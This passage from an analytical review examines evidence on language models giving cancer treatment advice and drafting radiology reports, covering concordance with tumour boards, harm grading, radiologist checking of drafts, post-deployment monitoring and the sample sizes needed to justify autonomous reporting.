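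Board members also judged whether the advice could harm the patient. They answered yes in 27% of their ratings of Gemma 3 (25 of 93) and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss (14 of 83). Although Gemma 3 agreed with the board more often on intent, its advice drew more warnings about harm, perhaps partly because gpt-oss so often put off a decision. The models sometimes made basic errors, such as mistaking a biopsy for surgery to remove the tumour or ignoring earlier radiotherapy mentioned in the record. They also recommended too little treatment after surgery for some high-risk patients and too much for some low-risk patients.

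Both models were small, and the prompt included an instruction to follow German and international guidelines but not the text of those guidelines. Larger models given the text might do better.

### Gemini with guidelines and MedGemma without

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the cases of 300 patients from a hospital in Ankara. Gemini 2.5 received each patient's summary and about 85,000 tokens of treatment guidelines from the US National Cancer Institute. A text-only version of MedGemma (27B) received only the summary.

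Two senior board members graded agreement and safety separately, without knowing which model had written which advice. A partial match was an acceptable plan that differed from the board's in sequence, intensity or scope. Advice was "potentially risky" if it could lead to poorer or delayed care, and "harmful" if it carried a plausible risk of clinically meaningful harm.

| Grade | Gemini 2.5 with guidelines | MedGemma, temperature 0 | MedGemma, temperature 1 |
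|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 81.7% | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| Partial match | 7.7% | 21.3% | 18.0% |
| No match | 10.7% | 21.7% | 19.7% |
| Safe | 83.7% | 62.3% | 62.7% |
| Potentially risky | 14.0% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Harmful | 2.3% | 12.3% | 14.7% |

Gemini did much better than MedGemma, but only Gemini had the guidelines in its prompt. The hospital's computers could not fit them into MedGemma's prompt, and the researchers did not run Gemini without them. Gemini's lead could therefore come from the guidelines, the model itself or both. The study is good evidence for the combination of Gemini and guidelines, but it does not show that a general-purpose model plans cancer treatment better than a medical one.

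The separate safety grades are more informative than the ranking. Raising MedGemma's temperature significantly improved its agreement with the board but did not make its advice safer. Gemini gave 49 risky or harmful recommendations but only 32 that did not match the board's, so at least 17 of the unsafe ones counted as full or partial matches.

### Too many tests and too much treatment

Yim and colleagues set a harder task by giving the models the patient's clinical notes instead of a prepared summary. They used records from several American hospitals and one in Germany. Experts' average ratings of the models' recommendations ranged from 2.0 to 3.6 out of 5.

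Models from every family tended to recommend too many next steps and more aggressive treatment than the boards had chosen. In the two datasets where annotators counted the recommendations, the boards averaged 1.8 or 1.9 per patient, and the models typically made three or more. In one case, the board thought a patient without symptoms was unlikely to have lymphoma and unanimously chose follow-up MRI scans. For the same patient, Gemma described a treatment-resistant lymphoma that had spread to the central nervous system and recommended palliative whole-brain radiotherapy.

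Part of the excess arises because a board may record its decision in a single sentence, while the models tried to produce a complete plan. Missing notes caused other errors. In one case, the model received only a single old report and planned treatment for advanced prostate cancer, while the board had asked for an endoscopy and biopsy.

The colorectal study provides clearer evidence of overtreatment because the researchers compared one main treatment category per patient. The board chose active surveillance, meaning regular checks without treatment, for 84 patients. At temperature 0, MedGemma recommended chemotherapy of the kind given before or after surgery for 49 of them (58%), compared with 8 (10%) for Gemini. If doctors had followed MedGemma's advice, those 49 patients would have faced the side effects of chemotherapy that the board considered unnecessary.

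The models also made the opposite mistake. Of the nine patients for whom the board recommended surgery or a similar procedure, MedGemma assigned seven to palliative chemotherapy and Gemini assigned six. Nine patients are too few to estimate a reliable error rate, but such an error could lead a patient to miss an operation.

In Mainz, gpt-oss brought up a PET-CT, a scan that shows where tissue is unusually active, for 13 of the 17 patients, and for five of them it made further planning depend on one. The board requested the scan for one patient. Each unnecessary PET-CT exposes the patient to more radiation and can delay treatment.

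### Differences between models

Some models recommend tests far more often than others, which can make their concordance misleading. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 patients with bile duct cancer and 50 with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

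| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, hepatocellular carcinoma | 33 of 50 (66%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Agreement, bile duct cancer | 40 of 50 (80%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Asked for more tests, bile duct cancer | 5 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Agreement when the model named a treatment, bile duct cancer | 38 of 45 (84%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

When Claude named a treatment for bile duct cancer, it matched the board about as often as GPT-5.4 did. Its lower overall score came almost entirely from cases where it requested tests instead, which the board wanted for only three patients. This resembles the trade-off between coverage and selective risk described earlier. Claude may have put off the hardest cases, so the 89% does not show that it plans better. Still, a hospital that looked only at overall concordance would miss the reason for the difference. The researchers asked about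 each patient only once and entered all the cases in one chat, so earlier patients could have influenced later answers.

In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists rated how well four models' advice agreed with a board's decisions on 151 patients in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina. The oncologists judged that the advice did not match the board's decision in 5.6% of ratings for ChatGPT-4o, 6.5% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking, 19.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. All four models received the guidelines from the year of the patient's diagnosis, so differences in access to guidelines do not explain the gap. Lower ratings were mostly due to incomplete advice rather than invented facts.

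The board's recommendations for the melanoma cases were also fairly easy to match. It recommended surgery alone for 102 of the 151 patients (68%), and 69 patients (46%) had only one realistic option. Differences between models appeared larger for patients who might need drug treatment, but the study was too small to confirm this.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google has also tested a text-only version of AMIE, the consultation system from the previous section, with real patients who had everyday complaints. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinic sent the transcript to the clinician who would see the patient.

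A supervising physician watched each of the 100 chats live by screen sharing. The supervisors were told to stop a chat if they feared the patient would harm themselves or someone else, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They did not stop any. In three cases they added a comment, for example to explain when the patient should seek emergency care. They could also correct errors by talking with the patient afterwards.

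AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but neither the patient nor the clinician received it. The lack of safety stops is therefore evidence about the conversations, not about what would have happened if patients had followed the plans.

Three physicians rated each pair of plans, one from AMIE and one from the patient's clinician, without being told which was which. Across 98 patients, the plans were similar in overall quality and did not differ significantly in appropriateness or safety. The clinicians' plans were rated significantly better on practicality and cost-effectiveness. The clinicians, most of them physicians, could examine the patient and consult the medical record, and many had read AMIE's transcript. AMIE had only the chat, which may be why it tended to consider more diagnoses and plan less economical tests. Better access to records might narrow this gap.

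The blinding worked only partly. Raters guessed at the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases). The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and Google funded it. Still, AMIE's plans were rated no better than those of clinicians working normally, unlike in the earlier studies with actors.

### What a match with the experts is worth

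Using concordance as the measure assumes that the experts' plan is right, but experts can be wrong. The Mainz board had overlooked a CT finding, and a model that agreed completely with the board would have missed it too.

Two different plans can also both be acceptable. *The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025) used five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, that an earlier study had sent to 21 specialist boards in Germany and Austria. The share of boards that supported the most popular plan ranged from 9% to 62% across the cases and averaged about 34%. If researchers scored these boards against a single correct plan, as they score models, a typical board would be marked right on only about a third of the cases.

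Four models received the same cases, with the written reports and a few images. Each model's most frequent answer matched the boards' most popular plan in one to three of the five cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched it in three, more than the average board did. But in another case, it recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery all 21 times, a plan that none of the 21 boards chose. Counting how often a model proposes a plan that no board would choose would be more useful than counting matches, since a plan with some expert support may be a reasonable alternative.

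The right plan can also depend on the hospital. In the melanoma study, oncologists at centres with limited access to immunotherapy tended to give recommendations for it lower marks for practical use.

Even when the experts are right, concordance does not measure the harm in the remaining cases. If c is the concordance, g the share of matching plans that are harmful and h the share of the other plans that are harmful, then

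share of harmful plans = c × g + (1 − c) × h

Suppose the board's plans are never harmful, so g is 0. A model with 90% concordance gives harmful advice to 5% of patients if half of its mismatches are harmful. A model with 80% concordance gives harmful advice to 2% if one in ten of its mismatches is harmful. The second model is safer, although it would rank lower in most of these studies.

### Few studies measure harm or follow patients

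Few studies grade how severe the harm from bad advice could be. The colorectal study graded safety on three levels, and the Mainz study assessed only whether advice was potentially hazardous. Babic and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 56 studies of cancer decisions, which concluded that researchers mostly assessed accuracy and appropriateness, and assessed safety and potential harm less consistently.

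Studies that follow patients are rarer still. Palzer and colleagues followed up four patients with bile duct cancer for whom GPT-5.4's advice had favoured surgery less than the board's. Surgeons removed the tumour completely in two of them, and both were still alive. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the tumour, and both patients later died. The board's choice helped some patients, but four cases are too few to show whether its advice or the model's was better overall.

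*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study with patient outcomes. It compares the recommendations of three models with the treatment that 13,614 Korean patients received between 2008 and 2020. Only 27–33% matched, depending on the model. The study then uses hazard ratios to compare survival between patients whose treatment matched the model's advice and those whose treatment did not. A ratio below 1 means a lower death rate in the matched group.

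| Model | Early-stage cancer | Advanced cancer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.74 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.85 | 1.48 |

Patients whose doctors agreed with ChatGPT-4o on treatment had a 26% lower death rate than other patients in early-stage cancer, but a 65% higher one in advanced cancer. This suggests that agreement between models and doctors is not a dependable sign of good treatment.

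These figures do not show that following a model's advice would prevent deaths in early cancer or cause them in advanced cancer. Doctors often avoided surgery and other curative treatments in patients with early cancer and weak livers, who were likely to do worse whatever their treatment. In advanced cancer, they often treated the tumour directly in patients whose livers still worked well, although the guidelines recommended drugs that act on the whole body. Yang and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but the registry lacked imaging details such as the exact position of the tumour, which can determine whether surgery is possible.

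No patient in the Korean study received treatment because a model recommended it, and none of the other studies compared the health of patients treated with and without a model's advice. There is therefore no direct evidence that such advice helps patients live longer or better. Studies of potential harm also need to be larger. Buhr and colleagues calculated that they would need 150 patients, almost nine times as many as they had, to reliably compare how often their two models gave potentially hazardous advice.

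## What expert review of drafts catches and misses

When a radiologist checks a model's draft, the number of errors that reach the patient's record depends on how many the draft contains and how many the radiologist catches. Reader studies of unedited reports assess only the draft. Fewer studies have radiologists work with the drafts.

### From draft to signature

Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago, has tested drafts for X-rays of all parts of the body in everyday work. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*:

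1. When an X-ray is complete, the record system sends it to a server with the reason for the examination and an earlier X-ray for comparison.
2. The model writes a draft, typically in three seconds.
3. The draft appears in a template in the radiologist's reporting software.
4. The radiologist compares the draft with the images, edits it and signs it.

A radiologist who reads an AI-drafted report before looking at the images may search only for the findings it mentions. Even without AI, radiologists sometimes stop looking once they have found one abnormality.

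Reviewers can also miss an error in a fluent sentence. The Northwestern model receives the name of the radiologist who will read the X-ray, presumably to imitate that person's style. Matching the style should reduce editing, but it also removes odd wording that might prompt the radiologist to look again.

Omissions are even harder to catch because they leave no sentence to check. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 20% of lung nodules and the model's drafts omit 30%. If the radiologist searches the image as thoroughly as when working alone and then reads the draft, a nodule goes unreported only when both miss it. That would be 6% of nodules if their misses are independent (0.2 × 0.3), and probably more in practice, because faint nodules are hard for both. If the radiologist checks only what the draft mentions, 30% go unreported, which is worse than having no draft. Searching first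 is safer but saves less time, because the draft then reduces only the time spent writing.

### Drafts in everyday use at Northwestern

The Northwestern researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using them. Average reporting time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a drop of 29.4 seconds (15.5%) with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. Reporting times did not change for colleagues who did not use drafts, so a general speed-up does not explain the drop. But radiologists could choose whether to use the draft template, and may have used it more often for simple X-rays.

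Radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports, half of them written with drafts, without knowing which ones had used a draft. They found no significant difference in accuracy or wording. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without them.

These results make a large rise in errors unlikely, but the study could have missed a smaller one. If 4% of ordinary reports contain a significant error, a simple comparison would need about 1,900 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%, and the review had 400. Corrections are an even weaker signal. They followed about 0.13% of reports, so at an error rate of 4%, only about one error in 30 leads to a correction.

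The radiologists' edits typically amounted to 31% of the words in the model's chest drafts and 63% in its drafts for other parts of the body, although many of these edits may have been stylistic.

For part of the study, software also searched the draft reports for 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, without alerting anyone. Radiologists identified 33 such cases in their final reports, and the software had flagged 24 of them. In the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists had described all but one of these nine as small, suspected or uncertain. Most radiologists had no access to the drafts, so this does not show how often someone who reads "no significant pneumothorax" would overlook one. The 33 cases also exclude any pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed.

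Drafts can also catch human errors. The software flagged a large pneumothorax that a preliminary reading had missed. The emergency department had sent the patient home after that reading, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later, when a senior radiologist noticed the pneumothorax.

### The Janus-Pro-CXR trial

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested draft reports with junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals. The drafts came from Janus-Pro-CXR, a chest X-ray model small enough to run on a laptop. For each of 296 patients, two junior radiologists separately reported on the X-rays, one with the draft and one without. A senior radiologist revised the reports before release.

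| Measure | Without draft | With draft |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Reporting time | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

Five experienced radiologists scored the juniors' reports. The scores varied less when the juniors had drafts, so the drafts may have helped mainly by preventing the worst reports. When the raters had to choose between the two reports on each patient, a majority preferred the one written with a draft in 54.3% of cases. Equally good reports would give about 50%, and with 296 patients the difference could be due to chance.

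The other results are also less precise than they appear. In *From Bench to Bedside*, a preprint on the trial, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that they randomised only six radiologists, three to each group. One unusually fast or careful radiologist could therefore have shifted a group's results, however many patients took part.

The pneumonia figures are harder to interpret. Both groups read the same patients' X-rays, but the juniors with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in about 48 more patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave them the confidence to turn uncertain descriptions into definite diagnoses. The juniors with drafts may have missed fewer pneumonias or accepted false ones from the model. The trial cannot show which, because its reference standard was the hospitals' own final reports, not CT.

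It also can't show whether patients received better reports, because the raters scored the juniors' versions rather than the ones senior radiologists had corrected.

### What the companies report

Aidoc has released a much larger comparison for First Read, its draft reporting product. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), independent specialists used a scale adapted from RADPEER to review more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had involved First Read.

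| Clinically significant discrepancies | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |

These results are preliminary and come from the product's maker. If they are confirmed, drafts prevent about 20 significant discrepancies per 1,000 CTs and 15 per 1,000 chest X-rays, which would be a substantial safety benefit. The CT result would be especially valuable because other evidence on CT is so scarce.

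The strength of this evidence depends on how the cases were assigned. Random assignment would make the two groups comparable. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, or if only some hospitals had it, the groups could differ in difficulty. Suppose drafts make no difference, and discrepancies occur in 1% of easy CTs and 8% of hard ones. The discrepancy rate would be 2.4% with First Read if 20% of those CTs were hard (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8%), and 4.4% without it if 49% were hard. A difference in difficulty that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could account for part of the result.

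In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Hall (2026) interviews Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic, the company behind Cognita CXR. She reports that drafts improved efficiency by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports. With that many reports, the gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but the figures would still be biased if radiologists used drafts mainly for easier cases.

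A 31% gain in efficiency could mean that radiologists completed 31% more X-ray reports per hour, which is 24% less time per report (1 − 1/1.31), or that each report took 31% less time, which is 45% more reports per hour (1/0.69 − 1).

### When checking takes longer

Time savings depend on the task and the person. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports with and without drafts from the model RaDialog. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI report findings* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists made diagnoses from 500 sets of written MRI findings, with and without help from the language model DeepSeek-R1.

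A separate study, *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* by Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), measured how long radiologists took to edit impressions. The last row of the table shows the editing times, as reported in the review of 101 studies by Huang and colleagues.

| Study | Task | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (Northwestern) | Reporting X-rays | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | −15.5% |
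| Bai and colleagues | Reporting chest X-rays | 147.6 s | 120.6 s | −18.3% |
| *Enhancing radiology workflows* | Writing chest X-ray reports | 114.3 s | 105.4 s | −7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Diagnosing from written MRI findings | 61 s | 53 s | −13% |
| Serapio and colleagues | Editing an impression | 12.2 s | 18.3 s | +50% |

The 7.8% time saving with RaDialog could be due to chance. One of the three radiologists became 27% faster, while another took 9% longer, though that slowdown could also be due to chance. Because of such differences, a hospital's average saving may depend on which radiologists try the software.

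In the impression study, the radiologists changed 12.3 words in a model's impression and 5.7 in the comparison text, which seems to have been a radiologist's impression. The model's text therefore needed more correction. But the study doesn't seem to have compared editing a draft with writing an impression from scratch, so it doesn't show that hospitals would save time by doing without drafts.

False findings in a draft also take time to rule out. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that older detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its detections are real.

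EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which radiologists read chest X-rays faster with AI but no more accurately.

### When the advice is wrong

Huang and colleagues point out in their review that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, is a greater risk when checking is complex. The risk is therefore probably higher for an abdominal CT than for a chest X-ray.

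The brain MRI study gives some idea of how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. The radiologists first diagnosed the cases alone, then repeated the task after a six-week break with DeepSeek-R1's diagnosis and reasoning in front of them. The table shows the results for the 500 cases.

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 362 | 24 |
| Wrong without AI | 104 | 10 |

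With the advice, the radiologists corrected 104 of their 114 wrong diagnoses (91%) but abandoned 24 of their 386 right ones (6%). Overall, their accuracy rose by 16 percentage points.

That 6% does not measure automation bias. Most of the 386 cases probably came with correct advice, so the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists accepted must have been higher. But some radiologists would probably have changed their minds after six weeks anyway, since they often disagree with their own earlier readings.

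Junior radiologists changed their diagnoses in 30% of cases and senior radiologists in 21%, and most changes in both groups were correct. Accuracy improved for every disease except subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, mainly because the juniors did not get better at diagnosing it.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning may have helped radiologists spot weak arguments. But better explanations sometimes make wrong diagnoses more convincing, and that may have happened here too.

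The radiologists in this study saw only written findings, so they could not check the advice against a scan. A more direct test of draft reporting would give radiologists the same images with a correct draft, with a draft containing a planted error, and with no draft. The Northwestern and Janus-Pro-CXR researchers planted no errors, so their results do not measure what share of errors radiologists catch.

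### Who benefits from AI advice

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI gave predictions for individual findings instead of writing a draft. With the predictions, the radiologists' average accuracy, measured against a panel of five experts, rose only from 90.09% to 90.61%.

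Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more from the AI, as one would expect, because they had more errors to correct. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, possibly because they could better judge when to trust themselves or the AI.

Both effects were small. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 percentage points less than equally well-calibrated peers, and those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate peers.

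These patterns are too weak a basis for deciding who should use drafts. Unaided accuracy was a significant predictor only after Martin accounted for calibration, and an earlier analysis of 140 radiologists from the same dataset found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who benefited. The link with calibration was not significant when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error.

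### How many errors remain

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain one clinically significant error each, and radiologists catch 80% of these errors. They correct 80 and miss 20, so 2% of the signed reports contain an error. If the same radiologists make significant errors in 4% of the reports they write without drafts, they would produce 40 reports with errors, twice as many as with drafts.

The result changes quickly with the catch rate and the quality of the drafts:

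| Share of errors caught | Errors left if 100 drafts have one | Errors left if 300 drafts have one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 15 |
| 80% | 20 | 60 |
| 60% | 40 | 120 |
| 40% | 60 | 180 |

If 100 drafts are faulty, radiologists have to catch more than 60% of the errors to leave fewer than the 40 they would make unaided. If 300 are faulty, they have to catch about 87%. Real drafts vary in quality at least this much, as the gap between AIRead and Lingshu in Seoul shows.

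Radiologists can also introduce errors of their own while editing. If d is the share of drafts with an error, k the share of those errors that radiologists catch, n the share of reports to which they add a new error and u their unaided error rate, drafts reduce errors when

d × (1 − k) + n < u

With d at 10%, u at 4% and n at 1%, the catch rate has to exceed 70% instead of 60%. All four rates need to be measured on the same kind of patients by the same graders. The unaided rate of 4% is a rough figure for everyday practice, and the human reports in Seoul did much worse under stricter grading.

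An average catch rate can also hide which kinds of errors remain. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors are fabrications, of which radiologists catch 95%, and 60 are omissions, of which they catch 70%. They again correct 80 errors (38 fabrications and 42 omissions), but 18 of the 20 that remain are omissions, so nearly all the remaining harm would come from abnormalities that nobody reported.

The error rate in signed reports is not enough to calculate what share of draft errors radiologists catch. Aidoc's reviewers found significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read. If 10% of the unedited drafts had contained such errors, and the radiologists had added none, they would have caught 76%. If only 3% had, they would have caught 20%. The difference matters to a hospital that plans to give its radiologists less time to check each draft.

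### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

Better drafts contain fewer errors, but radiologists may catch a smaller share of those that remain. A radiologist who has signed hundreds of correct drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be correct and may look at the image less closely.

A radiologist may correct a smaller share of errors when fewer drafts are wrong, even if they look just as closely. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as likely to appear when the draft is wrong as when it is right. If 10% of drafts are wrong, seeing the shadow raises the odds of an error from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%. If only 1% are wrong, it raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9%. A radiologist who changes the draft only when it is more likely wrong than right would correct it in the first case and leave it alone in the second. That is a poor rule for a dangerous condition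 such as pneumothorax, where even a 9% chance of error may justify another X-ray.

This would reduce the benefit of better models. If the share of faulty drafts fell from 10% to 2% and the catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, the number of errors left in 1,000 signed reports would fall by only 40%, from 20 to 12. The size of this effect in draft reporting is uncertain. Researchers could measure it by planting errors at different rates in sets of past cases.

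### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals already use software to find disagreements between radiologists and AI after a report is signed. The system in *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood) compares signed CT reports with the results of detection software. Of 12,412 CTs that the software had marked as positive, the system flagged 46 in which the radiologist had inadvertently disagreed with the AI result without engaging with it. The AI was right in 26 of them. In 85% of these cases, staff documented a correction and contact with the care team within 24 hours of the original signature.

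Northwell Health, an American hospital group, evaluated software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, by reviewing the scans on which the software and radiologists disagreed. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that they agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 CT scans. Expert chest radiologists judged the disagreements, according to Respiratory Therapy. This reduced the number of scans to check to about 700, but the review would not find a clot that both the software and the radiologist had missed.

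This blind spot matters more in draft reporting, because the signed report starts as the model's draft. When the signed report matches the draft, the draft may have been right, or the radiologist may have accepted its mistake. In Kottler's approach, as Hall describes it, a language model compares signed reports with the AI's output, and radiologists then review samples of both the agreements and the disagreements.

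Signed reports that agree with the draft also need checking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 signed reports, of which 9,500 agree with the draft and 500 do not. Radiologists re-read 400 from each group and find significant errors in 2% of the agreements and 20% of the disagreements. This suggests about 190 errors among all the agreements and 100 among the disagreements, so a hospital that reviewed only disagreements would miss about two-thirds of its errors. The estimate is rough because the 2% represents only eight reports, and the true number of errors among the agreements could be anywhere from about 80 to 370. The radiologists should also re-read the images before seeing either the draft or the signed report, or they may accept the same mistakes.

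Hospitals can more easily monitor how much radiologists edit drafts. Northwestern's system records each draft, the final report and the time the radiologist took. If radiologists make fewer changes over the months, the drafts may have improved or the radiologists may be checking less, and the editing record doesn't show which. Hospitals could find out, without putting any patient at risk, by regularly testing radiologists on past cases with planted errors.

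## Releasing reports without expert review

When nobody checks a model's reports, every error in them reaches the patient's record. Before releasing reports this way, a hospital would need to know how often the model makes serious errors on patients like its own, and how high the true rate could be given the size of the test. It would also need to know how those errors would affect patients, and whether the results still hold after the software or scanners change.

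### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose a hospital requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports contain a serious error. Finding no serious errors in a test of 500 reports would not show that a model meets this requirement, because a model that makes a serious error in 1 of every 200 reports has an 8% chance of passing the same test.

If p is the true error rate and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

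(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. A single error changes the result considerably:

| Serious errors found | Upper limit for n cases | Upper limit for 3,000 cases | Cases needed to reach 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 1 in 630 | 4,750 |
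| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 1 in 480 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 1 in 390 | 7,800 |

The hospital has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the model passes gives an unsafe model extra chances. Even a model with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error, so a sensible developer would plan a larger test that allows for a few errors.

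The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every serious error. If they miss one in five, finding none in 3,000 cases shows only that the rate is below 1 in 800.

Existing studies are much too small to show that a model meets the target. Lim and colleagues tested 478 patients, so even a perfect result could not have ruled out an error rate of 0.6%. AIRead, the best model, received a 3b in 5.3% of ratings. Treatment advice is no closer to the target. In the Boston trial of AMIE, supervisors stopped none of 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. In the colorectal cancer study, even the better system gave harmful advice to 2.3% of patients.

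A target of 1 in 1,000 may be unfairly strict, since the radiologists in Seoul received a 3b in 13.9% of ratings. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an autonomous tool should be no worse than the Royal College of Radiologists' standards for people who report chest X-rays. This standard is more reasonable, but testing it doesn't take fewer reports. If the model and the radiologists both make serious errors in 4% of reports, a study that gives them separate sets of cases would need about 4,700 reports from each to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the model is worse by one percentage point.

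A large number of examinations is not enough to show that a system is safe if nobody looks for errors. Harrison.ai has processed more than 16 million examinations with no reported serious incidents, according to its press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). If every serious incident had been noticed and reported, the rate would be below 1 in 5 million, but Nash and colleagues point out that people seldom report problems with medical devices.

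### Rare diseases

The overall error rate can be low even if the software misses every case of a rare disease. If 1 in 1,000 patients has the disease, those misses add only one error per 1,000 reports. The hospital therefore also needs the miss rate among patients who have the disease.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review from January 2026, reports that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show an abnormality. At the 1% rate, a test of 3,000 X-rays contains about 30 abnormal ones. Even if the model finds all 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 abnormal X-rays with no misses, which requires collecting 30,000 X-rays at that rate, or 300,000 for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients.

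Researchers can save effort by gathering known cases from several hospitals, but those cases may be more obvious than the ones a model would meet in ordinary work. Models that write whole reports are also harder to test because they cover so many findings. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that First Read is meant to cover more than 100 findings. At 300 cases each, that would take 30,000 positive examples, although one X-ray can supply several. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, quotes Louis Blankemeier, who heads Cognita, as saying of testing each finding separately, "We can't do every one." Palmer also points out that a written finding has more to check than an ordinary alert, including its location, severity and any change since the last image.

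### Releasing only normal reports

A narrower proposal is to let software report X-rays that it classifies as normal and send the rest to a radiologist. A normal report doesn't require measuring findings or locating them precisely. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten report-drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at both tasks.

European rules already allow two products to release some reports without expert review. Oxipit, a medical imaging company, received the first CE mark (the approval needed for sale in the European Union) for autonomous reports on chest X-rays with no abnormality. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for autonomous reports on screening mammograms. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that European programmes have two readers examine every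 mammogram, although Vara estimates that about 97% are normal. Under the new certificate, Vara's software can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate doesn't cover women with symptoms. Vara's best-known study tested a different way of using the software, so it provides only indirect evidence for this use.

Both products are classifiers, not language models. The developer can set the score below which an image gets a standard normal report, and measure how many abnormal images fall below it. A vision-language model has no such threshold for the whole report, and it may describe the same X-ray differently when run again. Since a normal X-ray needs only a standard sentence, a language model would add little and could introduce fabrications. The European approvals are therefore not evidence that a language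 model's reports are safe to release without expert review.

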